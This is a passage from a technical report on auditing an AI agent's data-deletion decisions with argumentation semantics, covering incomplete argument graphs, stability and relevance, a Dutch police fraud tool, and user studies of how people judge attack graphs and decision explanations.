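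Even if the search finds nothing, the decision may be undecided in some preferred extension and therefore missing from it. A decision can also belong to every preferred extension but not to the grounded one. For example, if the file contains no release notice, the two e-mails that disagree on whether the hold ended in May or in June produce two preferred extensions, one for each e-mail. A belongs to both because the hold has ended either way. The grounded extension contains only E, so under grounded semantics the agent would have to ask a person.

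Here the proof that deletion is the only defensible outcome has two cases. But each independent disagreement of this kind doubles the number of preferred extensions, so twenty produce more than a million. A clever program may avoid listing them all, but this isn't guaranteed.

Grounded semantics gives fewer answers, but they are easier to check. Every argument in the grounded extension also belongs to every preferred extension, so, given the recorded arguments, a finite number for A proves that deletion is defensible and that keeping the profile is not.

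### An omission that passes every step

Now add one argument to the deletion request:

- **F**: the release notice concerns another case. F attacks C.

This is the mistake from the discussion of Moghaddam's validator, where a notice for hold LH-0471 appeared as evidence that LH-0417 had ended. Recomputing the graph reverses the decision:

| Argument | Without F | With F |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete, because the customer asked | Accepted, 3 | Rejected, 4 |
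| B: keep, because of the legal hold | Rejected, 2 | Accepted, 3 |
| C: the legal department has released the hold | Accepted, 1 | Rejected, 2 |
| D: keep, because it is a finance record | Rejected, 2 | Rejected, 2 |
| E: it is not a finance record | Accepted, 1 | Accepted, 1 |
| F: the notice concerns another case | Not in the record | Accepted, 1 |

The company should have kept the profile, but the original record, without F, still passes all seven steps. Its numbers are correct and its proof is valid. The 1 beside C means only that nobody recorded an objection to C, though a reviewer could easily think it means C is beyond dispute.

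The proof helps a reviewer decide where to look for missing arguments. However many arguments are added to the graph, the same numbers remain a valid proof as long as there is no new attack on A, C or E. Further reasons for or against B and D therefore cannot overturn the deletion. The reviewer only needs to look for missing attacks on A, C and E, and should start with C and E because they have no recorded objections. A missing attack could also come from an argument already in the graph, for instance if something in D turned out to contradict C.

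### Three ways to search

**Critical questions.** An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of argument, such as relying on an expert's opinion or on a document, and it comes with a list of questions that test arguments of that kind. C relies on a document, so a checklist might ask:

- Is the release notice genuine?
- Did the person who signed it have the authority to do so?
- Does it concern this hold and this customer?
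- Has a later notice replaced it?

The third question leads the reviewer to F if they open the notice and compare the numbers. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary will read that the hold has been released and tick the box. A checklist also covers only the arguments already in the graph. Four questions about one release notice won't reveal a second hold unless someone adds a question about other holds.

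Engineers can use schemes to write rules as well. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes a tool for detecting fraudulent web shops. Many of the tool's rules follow one pattern, in which a feature is present if the software detects it or an analyst observes it. When the two conflict, the analyst's observation prevails. A comparable rule for the deletion agent would let an employee's reading of the notice override the agent's.

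The reviewer can search for every clause that concerns the same action (deleting, erasing, retaining or preserving) or the same object (the profile, the account or customer data). This could reveal, for example, a complaints policy that requires the company to keep the data of customers with open complaints. It would not reveal F, because F is a fact about a document and not a policy clause.

The search has to cover the text of the policies as well as the coded rules. A script can list every coded rule that concludes "delete" or "do not delete", or that disables such a rule, but it cannot list a clause that nobody coded. Such a clause may also be hard to find by its wording, since one about "closing customer relationships" may require deletion without using the word.

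The search is more useful if it also covers case documents. Someone who looked up this customer in the legal department's files would find hold LH-0417 but no release, which should lead them to ask where the agent's notice came from.

Another person or program can build a second graph from the same policies and files without seeing the first. Comparing the two shows which arguments appear in only one. The second builder would find F by reading the notice carefully, and might also find the second hold or the complaints policy. This method is the broadest but takes the most work, so a company would probably reserve it for samples and for decisions that are hard to undo.

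Comparing two graphs also gives a rough estimate of how many objections both builders missed. Suppose the first builder finds eight objections, the second finds nine, and six appear on both lists. The second builder found three quarters of the first builder's objections. If it also found three quarters of all the objections, there are twelve in total. The two lists contain eleven between them, so both builders missed about one. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both builders tend to miss the same objections, which is likely if they use the same language model or the same outdated copy of the hold register.

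Applied to three possible omissions, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | F: notice for another case | A second live hold | An uncoded clause on open complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical questions about C | Found, if the reviewer opens the notice | Missed, unless a question covers other holds | Missed |
| Search for related clauses | Missed, unless it covers case documents | Missed, unless it covers hold registers | Found, if the wording matches |
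| Independent second graph | Found, if the builder reads the notice | Found, if the builder searches the registers | Found, if the builder starts from the policies |

### Which unknowns could change the outcome

These searches may leave the reviewer with more open questions than anyone has time to settle. Research on incomplete argument graphs helps the reviewer choose which ones to pursue. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2024) uses graphs with four lists instead of two: certain arguments, uncertain arguments, certain attacks and uncertain attacks. A completion is an ordinary argument graph made by deciding whether each uncertain item is present or absent.

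An argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion. This resembles the stable normative explanations of the previous section, but here the unknowns are arguments and attacks that someone has listed. If an argument isn't stable, we can ask which unknowns are relevant. Adding or removing an item is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of decisions that fixes the argument's status. The set is minimal if leaving any one decision open would make the status uncertain again.

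Suppose the reviewer of the deletion has three open questions. One is F. Another is G, the earlier argument that the hold covers only the customer's e-mails, which attacks B. The last is K, that the finance department also lists the profile as marketing data, which attacks D. There are eight completions, but K makes no difference in any of them because E already defeats D. That leaves four cases:

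| F: notice concerns another case | G: hold covers only e-mails | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Delete |
| Absent | Present | Delete |
| Present | Absent | Keep |
| Present | Present | Delete |

A is not stable, because one of the four cases leads to keeping the profile. Ruling out F or establishing G would make the deletion stable. The reviewer can therefore open the release notice first. If it concerns the right hold, the reviewer doesn't need to check G or K. If it doesn't, the outcome depends only on the scope of the hold.

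#### A right decision with a wrong reason

In the last row of the table, the company was entitled to delete the profile because the hold never covered it, but the recorded reason, that the hold had ended, was false. A reviewer who checks only whether A is stable would be satisfied once G is established, and would not learn that the agent had misread the notice.

Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, offer a way to detect this by asking which unknowns determine whether a whole set of arguments remains an extension. For the recorded set {A, C, E}, G is irrelevant but F is decisive, because the set cannot defend itself against F and is no longer admissible if F is present. Xiong and Zhang call an unknown strongly relevant if a stable answer cannot be reached without settling it, which is true of F here. Auditors should ask both questions,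 because a misread notice will cause problems in other cases even if this customer's profile was free to go.

The question about sets is also easier to compute in some cases. Xiong and Zhang give polynomial methods for finding the relevant unknowns under admissible and stable semantics. Preferred semantics is harder, and they found no fast method for grounded semantics. Odekerken, Borg and Bex prove that deciding stability for a single argument under grounded semantics is coNP-complete, as it is for stable normative explanations. They also prove that deciding relevance for a single argument under grounded semantics is NP-complete. Even so, Odekerken reports exact algorithms for relevance under grounded semantics that are fast enough for graphs with hundreds of arguments.

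However, unknown arguments are seldom independent. A single unknown fact may create several arguments, and two facts may exclude each other. A graph that treats arguments as separate items will include impossible completions, such as one in which the notice concerns only LH-0417 and also only LH-0471. Odekerken concludes that rules and facts are a better basis for this kind of analysis. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, by Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, studies stability and relevance in that form. Relevance is harder to compute with rules and facts because the program may combine only consistent facts.

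Someone has to list F as a possibility before a program can calculate whether it matters, because none of these methods discovers it. Critical questions are a good source of such possibilities, since each question about C suggests an argument that would defeat C if the answer were unfavourable.

### Stability and relevance at the Dutch police

The Dutch police have used these ideas since September 2019 to help people report online trade fraud. Reports used to arrive with important facts missing, so analysts had to contact the victims. Their software now extracts facts from the victim's description and lets the victim correct them. If any further answer could change its advice, it asks a relevant question and checks again. Otherwise, it gives its advice.

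Odekerken describes a system with 43 rules and 15 facts that it can ask about. Each fact may be true, false or unknown, which gives about 14.3 million combinations, or about 5.4 million without the contradictory ones. In a test on 160,000 sets of facts, a stability check took 1.7 milliseconds on average. The check uses an approximation that is exact only under certain conditions, and the method for choosing relevant questions is also approximate. Odekerken reports that this method works well for the fraud rules but did not test its accuracy on others.

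By the time of her thesis, people had used the system more than 300,000 times. Human analysts, who usually decide independently of its advice, agreed with it on around 85% of complaints. Some disagreements arose because the analyst had later information, for instance that the police had since classified the web shop as fraudulent. The agreement rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many arguments were missing, because an analyst and a program can overlook the same objection and reach the same conclusion.

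Mistakes also do less harm here than in a deletion. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, victims can always ignore the advice and file a report, and the police process every report regardless.

The most useful lesson for a compliance team comes from how Odekerken worked out rules with the police's experts. Identifying the rules for fraud was relatively straightforward, but constructing rules for counterarguments was harder. For example, the police normally reject a fraud complaint if the buyer has waited less than five days after the promised delivery date. When the team extended the system to attempted fraud, where the buyer becomes suspicious and never pays, the experts found it hard to say whether the same objection should apply. A display that immediately showed how changing the facts altered the conclusions helped, as did a series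 of sample cases for the experts to judge. A company could test its deletion rules with sample cases too, by showing the legal department one with a released hold, one with a second hold and one with a notice for the wrong customer, and asking what the agent should do in each.

The police's web-shop tool also shows analysts what could change its advice. In one sample report, a shop seems legitimate, but the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account. The analyst can check this by making a payment. The deletion record could contain a similar note: "This decision would change if the release notice concerned another hold. To check, compare the notice's number with LH-0417."

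## How people judge arguments when they see the attack graph

A program computes the status of an argument from the attacks alone. A reviewer looking at the same graph also reads the text of the arguments, knows something about legal holds, and may never have heard of grounded semantics. If the reviewer reaches a different result from the program, they must either trust the calculation or learn the rule behind it. Researchers have tested how people judge small sets of conflicting arguments, mostly with students and other volunteers rather than auditors.

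### Confidence after an answered objection

In the deletion request, B defeats A until C defeats B and so restores A. This is called reinstatement, and all the standard semantics accept a restored argument as fully as one that nobody ever attacked. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people do the same. One of their examples runs roughly like this:

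1. The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
2. Alex's car got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
3. The garage was closed today, so the car did not get a new battery.

Twenty people read six such sets of arguments, one argument at a time. After each argument, they rated their confidence in the first argument's conclusion on a seven-point scale. Confidence fell when the objection appeared and rose after the reply, but not to its original level.

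In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment with 130 volunteers, 103 of whom gave complete answers. The average rating was 5.61 for the first argument alone and 5.21 after the objection and the reply, a small but statistically clear difference. In a second version, new participants saw all three arguments at once, and their ratings were about as low as those given after the reply in the first version. In a third, participants first read general rules, for example that a closed garage cannot change a battery. Their ratings were higher overall, but confidence still recovered only partly after the reply.

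One explanation is that people trust an argument less if anyone has attacked it, even unsuccessfully. Another is that participants put their own doubts aside until the experimenter raises one. Once the battery is in dispute, for example, it may occur to them that Alex could have changed it at home. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues conclude that the evidence isn't yet enough to choose between such explanations.

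If the second explanation is right, it would be good for an audit, because a reviewer who starts to wonder about the release notice is closer to checking its source. It would also be a reason not to show reviewers only a shortened explanation. Most of the short forms described earlier leave out B and D, so reviewers may trust them more than the full tree, even though they defend the same decision with the same evidence.

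### Sixty-one students on a treasure island

These experiments used three or four arguments at a time. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments each, 60 arguments in all, and showed participants a drawing of each graph next to the text.

The 61 undergraduates had to imagine arriving on an island with buried treasure, where some of the islanders lie. In one set, Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. Hans says that Irina is not trustworthy and that there is treasure behind the bridge. Irina and Jenny each name another place and accuse nobody. Greg's argument therefore attacks Hans's, and Hans's attacks Irina's. All the semantics accept the arguments of Greg, Irina and Jenny and reject Hans's. The story was invented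 so that nobody could use outside knowledge.

Participants were instructed to trust an islander unless they had a good reason not to, and the instructions included three explained examples with two arguments each. Each student then worked through six of the twelve graphs, marking every argument "accept", "undecided" or "reject". They first answered alone, then discussed the set in a group, usually of three, and then gave a final answer alone.

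Cramer and Guillaume compared the final answers with the predictions of six semantics. When a semantics allows several extensions, it predicts "accept" for an argument that belongs to all of them, "reject" for one that every extension attacks, and "undecided" for the rest. The table shows how many answers three of the semantics predicted correctly. If participants had answered at random, each semantics would have predicted about 33% of the answers correctly.

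| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 students with mostly coherent answers | 27 of these who used the demanding strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 74.97% | 82.79% | 73.09% |
| CF2 | 75.46% | 82.24% | 79.75% |
| Preferred | 68.42% | 75.17% | 73.70% |

The other three semantics (semi-stable, stage and stage2) scored between 62.79% and 68.36% for the whole group. The difference between grounded and CF2 semantics was not significant.

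#### What CF2 semantics accepts

Baroni, Giacomin and Guida introduced CF2 in 2005. It works through the graph in the direction of the arrows:

1. Group together any arguments that can reach one another along the arrows. An argument outside every cycle forms a group of its own.
2. Start with a group that no other group attacks, and choose as many of its arguments as possible without choosing two that conflict.
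3. Delete every argument in later groups that a chosen argument attacks, and continue with what remains.

Suppose three e-mails each say that the legal hold has ended, but the first also says the second is forged, the second says the third is forged, and the third says the first is forged. All three attack B. Grounded and preferred semantics leave A undecided, because no e-mail can be defended without contradiction. CF2 accepts A, because it allows any one of the three e-mails to be chosen, and each one defeats B.

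The company would then delete the profile based on an e-mail, even though another e-mail contains the claim that it is forged and no accepted argument counters that claim. The set is not admissible, so no admissible dispute tree could justify the decision. Cramer and Guillaume mention another drawback of CF2 for anyone who builds arguments with ASPIC+, which is that the accepted conclusions may not include everything that follows from them by strict rules.

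#### The simple and the demanding strategy

Cramer and Guillaume call an answer about an argument coherent if it fits the student's own answers about that argument's attackers. An argument has to be accepted if all its attackers are rejected, and rejected if any attacker is accepted. If an attacker is undecided, the argument can't be accepted. By this test, 86.7% of the answers were coherent, and 49 of the 61 students gave coherent answers more than 80% of the time.

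Of these 49 students, 22 used a simple strategy of marking an argument "undecided" whenever there was some reason to doubt it. Grounded semantics predicts this very well. The other 27 tried to reason further, for example by concluding that B is defeated whichever e-mail is genuine, and CF2 predicted their answers best. Students were put in this second group if they gave even one coherent answer that differed from the grounded prediction, so grounded semantics was bound to do worse there than among the other 22. This selection doesn't explain why CF2 also predicted their answers better than preferred semantics did.

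The students' overall scores for agreement and coherence do not prove on their own that they understood the graphs. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so someone who ticked "undecided" every time without reading the arguments would match it on 80% of them, more than the students did. That person would also beat the students on coherence. Only the four arguments with no attackers have to be accepted, so "undecided" is a coherent answer for the other 56, or 93.3%. The students did not answer this way.

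#### Where the semantics disagree

All six semantics give identical predictions for six of the twelve graphs. In three of these, every argument is accepted or rejected. Two of those three have no cycle, and in the third an unattacked argument settles a mutual attack. In the other three graphs, all six semantics leave every argument undecided. The semantics disagree only on the remaining six graphs, each of which contains an unsettled cycle.

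It is less clear whether the students' departures from the predictions also came mainly from cycles, because Cramer and Guillaume show the answers for each argument as shaded squares and give no separate percentage for graphs without cycles. In *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, Cramer and van der Torre (2023) break down the same data for the 27 students who used the demanding strategy. Most of these students agreed with CF2 on eleven graphs. The exception had a ring of six arguments, and two neighbouring arguments in the ring both attacked the same argument outside it.

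If one accepts every second argument in the ring, the accepted set always includes one of the two neighbours that attack the outside argument, so the outside argument is rejected. CF2 also allows one to accept just two opposite members, which can leave out both neighbours, so it predicts "undecided". Of the 27 students, 33% agreed with CF2's prediction and 60% followed the alternating pattern. Cramer and van der Torre propose a revised semantics, SCF2, that handles the ring as most of these students did. SCF2 fit the data better than CF2 and grounded semantics, but not significantly so, and it still needs to be tested on new participants.

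These findings don't oblige a company to adopt CF2 or SCF2. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues argue that anyone who uses experiments to support a theory of how people should argue has to explain why people's actual behavior is relevant. An auditor has good reason to insist that every accepted argument be defended against its attackers, even if many students don't. The findings are more useful as a warning about what reviewers will assume if nobody tells them the rule for accepting arguments.

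### Finding the attacks in a text

A reviewer has to agree that the arrows are right before applying any rule. In *Reasoning on conflicting information*, Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) asked 130 students in Luxembourg to draw the graph themselves. The paper is a fuller report of a study that predates the treasure island one, and some of its results appeared in a 2018 conference paper. The students read three to five arguments, for instance about whether a substance is an enzyme, and drew an arrow for each attack they saw. They then judged the arguments. They did both tasks alone, then in a group, then alone again.

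On their own, the students found about 64% of the attacks the researchers had built into the texts, and after the discussion they found about 80%. When they left out an arrow, they were correct about 80% of the time, both before and after the discussion.

The students found some arrows harder to identify than others. In one graph, studies from Harvard and Oxford contradict each other, so each attacks the other. Even after discussion, only 55% of the students drew the arrow from the first to the second. In another graph, an attack was meant to run in only one direction, because the attacking argument cited more recent publications, but the students tended to draw it in both.

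That arrow resembles the ones between company policies, where a later or higher-ranking clause prevails. A reviewer who sees a single arrow from B to A, with no priority shown beside it, may well think an arrow is missing. The treasure-island experiment gives no evidence on this, because all its attacks were claims that somebody is untrustworthy. Such attacks are undercuts, which need no ranking.

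#### Judging alone

The simplest graph in the study was a chain of three arguments, like A, B and C in the deletion request. It has no cycle, and every semantics accepts A. Before the group discussion, the students' answers about A did not differ significantly from random answers. They clearly favoured accepting it only after the discussion. This is a problem for compliance teams, since many reviewers work through files alone. However, the students had no ready-made graph or computed result, and a good record would include both.

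Guillaume and colleagues concede that some participants may have gone along with the majority of their group during discussion, so the final answers may overstate how many people understood the arguments.

#### "Either way, the hold has ended"

Sixty of the students judged a graph in which two arguments attack each other and both defeat an objection to A. It has the same structure as the file with two e-mails, one dating the end of the hold to May and the other to June. Most students accepted A, rejected the objection, and left the two conflicting arguments undecided. Preferred semantics and CF2 give the same result. Rahwan and colleagues similarly found that confidence recovered about as well with two conflicting replies as with one.

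Under grounded semantics, the agent would stop and ask a person which e-mail is right. Both e-mails imply that the hold has ended, but at least one is wrong and the other may be too, so that conclusion is less safe than it looks. Many reviewers will still regard the question as a waste of time, because the hold has ended on either version. However, Rahwan and colleagues quote Horty, who wrote in 2002 that most of the people he had shown an example of this kind distrusted its conclusion, though he had not done a formal survey. A company that chooses grounded semantics should state in the record that both e-mails may be wrong, or reviewers may override the agent's question as a technicality.

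#### Answers that ignore the drawing

CF2 and preferred semantics predicted students' final answers about the arguments better from the graph Guillaume and colleagues had intended than from the graph each student had just drawn. CF2 predicted 72.4% of the answers from the intended graph and 63.6% from the students' drawings, while preferred semantics predicted 68.0% and 63.4%. Grounded semantics did better with the students' drawings (55.4% against 49.2%), but it was the weakest predictor with either graph.

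The students seem to have gone back to the text, or at least not worked systematically from the arrows. A reviewer may do the same and approve the deletion for a reason that appears nowhere in the graph, so a signature on the file isn't evidence that the reviewer followed the recorded reasoning.

Grounded semantics predicted far fewer answers in this task than in the earlier treasure island task. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that the larger graphs and the unfamiliar story made this task harder, so more people chose "undecided", but they had not tested this explanation. If it is right, large and abstract graphs will make reviewers more likely to be undecided even where the record supports a definite answer.

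### The same arrows with different stories

Graphs with the same arrows can lead to different judgments if the arguments are about different things. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2019), in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, describe an experiment with two stories of the same formal structure:

- A weather service predicts rain. A more accurate service predicts a dry day, but a trustworthy newspaper reports that this second service has cut its resources.
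- A car dealer says that a used car needs little work. A mechanic whom a friend recommended says it needs a lot, but the friend then calls to say that the mechanic made unnecessary repairs to his car.

Participants judged the two stories differently, apparently because they used their own knowledge of the subject. A compliance officer who has dealt with forged release notices will likewise read C differently from a colleague who has not.

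People may not agree on which arrows a graph should have. Hunter and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Polberg and Hunter for this point and attribute the disagreement partly to arguments that leave something unsaid. In their example, Jack and Jill are on a train that a travel app predicts will arrive on time. Jill trusts the app, so she takes its prediction as a reason to expect the train to be on time. Jack has learned not to rely on the app, so he takes the argument to be only about what the app displays, not about when the train will arrive.

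"Release notice found" has the same weakness. It could mean that a document with that title exists or that the hold is over, and only the second meaning attacks B. An argument's label should therefore include its conclusion, as in "The release notice for LH-0417 is valid, so the hold no longer applies."

When a graph has several preferred extensions, a reviewer may also find a conclusion more believable if more of them contain it. Toniolo, Norman and Oren investigated whether people do this in *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*. In purely qualitative examples, participants tended to agree with a scoring method based on this idea. Counting extensions would be risky in an audit, because the count depends on how someone divided the evidence into arguments. If the register lists the hold as open, one e-mail gives its end date as May and another gives June, there are three preferred extensions.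 Two of them support deletion, even though both e-mails may come from the same badly informed clerk.

### Designing a record for human readers

Nobody in these experiments reviewed a company's decisions. Cramer and Guillaume also didn't compare people who saw the graph with people who had only the text, so their results don't show how much the graph helped. The implications for designing a record are therefore inferences, though most take little effort to put into practice.

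If someone has the authority to settle cycles in a company's rules, the company should do so before the agent runs, for example by ranking the hold rule above the deletion rule. A cycle that an outside argument resolves can stay, as long as that argument is easy to find in the record. The company must not invent a ranking to make the graph easier to read, because if the legal and privacy departments really disagree, or the register contradicts an e-mail, the cycle is the most important thing in the file.

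The record should show the computed status next to each argument, so reviewers don't have to work it out by eye. It should also state the acceptance rule in plain language. For grounded semantics, steps 3 to 6 of the recomputation procedure are short enough to print in full. The text has to begin with the arguments that nothing attacks, because otherwise a reader could let the May e-mail defend itself against the June one.

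An undecided argument needs a short reason as well, such as "A is undecided because two e-mails give different dates for the end of the hold". Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the conflict is unresolved or the program failed to finish.

The sign-off form, like the dialogue transcript, should record the reviewer's judgment of an argument separately from the argument's computed status. The volunteers who lost some confidence in Alex's breakdown had only one scale for expressing both.

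## Whether explanations help reviewers understand decisions and find errors

The experiments on attack graphs tested how people judge arguments, but not whether explanations help people review decisions. Studies of that question use three measures: whether readers say they understand an explanation, whether they answer questions about it correctly, and whether they catch a wrong decision.

A reviewer can do well on the first two measures and still fail the third. Suppose the agent has again mistaken the notice that released hold LH-0471 for a release of LH-0417. A reviewer reads the dispute tree and finds it clear. Asked why the agent deleted the profile despite the hold, the reviewer answers that the legal department had released it, which is the agent's reason. But LH-0417 is still in force, so the reviewer has approved the destruction of evidence. An audit record has to help reviewers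 do well on the third measure, and results on the first two are at best indirect evidence that it does.

The share of decisions a reviewer judges correctly is also a poor measure of how well they find errors. Suppose 5 of 100 deletions are wrong. A reviewer who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. A reviewer who catches four of the five errors but also questions ten proper deletions is right only 89% of the time, yet most companies would prefer the second reviewer. A useful study therefore has to report caught errors and false alarms separately.

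### Readers who say they understand

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) is the study closest to policy decisions. Its explanations come from penalties and counterfactuals, not attack graphs. The example is a program that schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies. One forbids understaffing a shift, another normally requires a nurse's two weekly days off to be consecutive, and the other 18 record individual nurses' preferences.

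The program may violate a policy, but it pays a penalty. An understaffed shift costs 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, and any other violation costs 3 points. The program looks for a schedule with the lowest penalty. To explain part of that schedule, it takes four steps:

1. The user fills in a question template, for example to ask why Zelda has 3 February 2024 off.
2. The program adds a constraint that forces the opposite, so Zelda cannot have that day off.
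3. It searches for the best schedule under this constraint.
4. It lists the policies that the new schedule violates, using a sentence that someone wrote in advance for each policy.

Zelda wants her first weekly day off to be a Saturday, and 3 February was a Saturday. The explanation includes her preference and the reason that every possible schedule without this day off would violate a policy.

#### "All possible schedules"

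The second question is why Howard does not have the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no recorded preferences, so the solver has to consider everyone else's and gets stuck in a huge search. The program waits five seconds for a better schedule, then cancels the search and uses the latest one it has. In that schedule Yanni, who prefers the day shift, works at night. The explanation, much like Zelda's, is that if Howard had the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", including the one about Yanni's preference. It comes with a note that there may be other schedules "which violate different policies".

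The canceled search had not established that every schedule giving Howard the day shift violates a policy. A completed search finds the lowest penalty of any schedule that gives him the day shift, but this one found a schedule with a penalty of 3, which proves only that the lowest is at most 3. The lowest could be 0, in which case Howard could have had the day shift without any violation, and the explanation would be false.

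The note was meant to show that the choice of Yanni was arbitrary, but it also implies that every alternative violates something, which the program had not proved. Readers saw the text but not the solver's output, so they could not have discovered the timeout.

Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Converted from percentages, the answers were:

| Answer | Zelda | Howard |
|---|---|---|
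| It made sense at once | 9 | 9 |
| It made sense after rereading | 2 | 3 |
| It did not make sense | 1 | 0 |
| Understanding rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | 11 | 10 |
| It did not give enough information | 3 | 5 |

The explanation with the unproven claim made sense to as many people as the other one. A few more wanted additional information about Howard, and one suggested replacing the note with all the reasons for the decision. They may have sensed a gap, but no survey question could show whether anyone doubted the word "all". The sample is also so small that if 9 out of 12 people give an answer, the true share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

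A company that uses this method should record how each search ended and word the explanation to match, for example, "The best schedule found before the time limit violates Yanni's preference." Some solvers can also report a lower bound on the penalty. A bound above 0 would justify the word "all" even if the search didn't finish.

The explanation should also include the penalty points. Leaving a shift one nurse short adds 6 points, while violating three nurses' preferences adds 9. If the penalties are summed, the program will understaff the shift rather than violate the three preferences. This is surprising because Merhout and Inclezan gave preferences the lower penalty on the grounds that violating them would not threaten hospital operations. In an argument graph that ranks staffing above preferences, no number of preferences could outweigh the staffing rule. A hospital may want either arrangement,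 but a list of violated policies without points doesn't show which one it has.

#### Eight doctors and a skeptical answer

Professionals who have to defend a decision may be harder to satisfy. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians from two German hospitals to assess ten real cases of sudden loss of consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, a faint, and a seizure with psychological causes. The physicians first gave their own diagnosis and then rated three kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

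- an attribution, which names two features of the case that support the diagnosis
- a counterfactual, which describes features that would have led to each of the other diagnoses
- an exclusion, which gives reasons for ruling out the other diagnoses

These explanations are sentences built from templates, not argument graphs. The attributions were rated the most comprehensible and plausible, but most of the physicians gave all three kinds low scores when rating whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

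Interviewees said they had no information about the reliability of the explanations or the uncertainty of the predictions. They also disliked getting the same types of explanation for every case, however simple or ambiguous. A dispute tree would partly address this second complaint, because its shape depends on the objections in the case. It would not supply the missing information about reliability and uncertainty, because an accepted argument looks the same whether its source is reliable or doubtful.

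The physicians often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations, yet they gave low ratings to the program's exclusions. Liedeker and colleagues suspect that the program's exclusions were not specific enough. A deletion record could have the same problem. "No other hold applies" is a weak statement unless the record also lists which registers the agent searched and when.

To write an attribution, the researchers started with the two features that had most influenced the prediction. If a feature was not on the medical experts' list of relevant ones, they replaced it with a less influential feature that was. This would be unacceptable in an audit because it hides any case in which the model relied on something irrelevant. It also makes the explanations more plausible, so their high plausibility ratings are partly a result of the editing.

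The paper also mentions an earlier study by Grando and colleagues, who used a form of structured argumentation to explain patients' unusual responses to treatment. In certain situations, clinicians preferred fewer explanations and preferred text to graphics. These preferences can help a company design a screen, but they don't show which format would help someone find a mistake.

### Readers who answer questions correctly

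Comprehension questions are a stricter test because readers can get them wrong. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare a dialogue with a single explanation. Participants read about Roomie, a household robot that appears to be offline although its app shows an internet connection. Everyone started with the question "Why are you disconnected?" One group then received a single explanation. The other could choose from four follow-up questions that challenged Roomie's answers, and could stop at any point.

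Of 100 people recruited online, 97 finished. They answered four multiple-choice questions about the causes of the problem and rated their satisfaction.

| Group | People | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question only | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

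The difference between the two main groups is large and statistically significant. But each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would average 1.0. The single-explanation group scored well below that, which suggests that its explanation lacked the facts needed for most of the questions and left people with wrong ideas about them. Vasileiou and colleagues give a similar reason. They say this group received only the information that the method assumed they lacked, and could not ask for more.

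The experiment therefore compares two amounts of information as well as two formats. Nobody received all the dialogue's facts in one text, so it is unclear how much the dialogue itself contributed. Comparing the two dialogue subgroups does not help, because participants chose how many questions to ask, and the more curious ones may have scored higher anyway.

Roomie's explanations were also correct. The method aims to help people understand a decision from the system's point of view, even if they disagree with it, so its last move is called "understand" instead of "agree". Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every completed dialogue achieves this understanding, because in the worst case the person can add all the system's arguments to their picture of what the system believes. For the misread release notice, the dialogue would succeed if the reviewer could accurately restate the agent's mistaken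 reasoning.

Another online experiment, with 72 people, tested explanations of a neural network that sorts news articles into four topics. A diagram showed groups of words as arguments for or against the predicted topic. When participants saw only the strongest argument on each side, they chose the correct topic more than 80% of the time. When they had to find the phrase that matched a group of words, they were right 65.5% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Most of them had no experience with language technology, so this is a respectable result.

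The same participants compared the diagrams with LIME and SHAP, two common methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction. They found that the diagrams gave more insight into the network than either method. They also reported more trust in the diagrams than in SHAP, but not significantly more than in LIME.

However, the researchers used only articles for which the network was more than 95% confident, because participants might otherwise reject an explanation when the network itself was at fault. This makes sense for a test of clarity, but an auditor needs the cases the researchers removed. People's trust in a diagram when the network is confident doesn't show whether they would distrust it when the network is wrong.

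### Readers who check a result

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked participants to decide whether recommendations followed from a list of rules. About half of the recommendations did not. In one version of the task, participants saw rules describing an alien's food preferences, the current conditions (such as a rainy weekend) and a list of recommended ingredients. In the other version, the alien was ill and the recommendation was a set of drugs.

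Aliens served the same purpose here as the treasure island did in Cramer and Guillaume's experiment, because nobody could use prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 600 people for six experiments and analyzed the answers of about 450, after excluding those who had made mistakes in the practice questions. The main effects on response time were:

| Change in the explanation | Recipes | Medicine |
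|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 seconds longer | 3.3 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | 8.4 seconds longer | 4.6 seconds longer |
| New concepts written into the rules that use them, not defined on separate lines | 15.3 seconds shorter | 11.8 seconds shorter |

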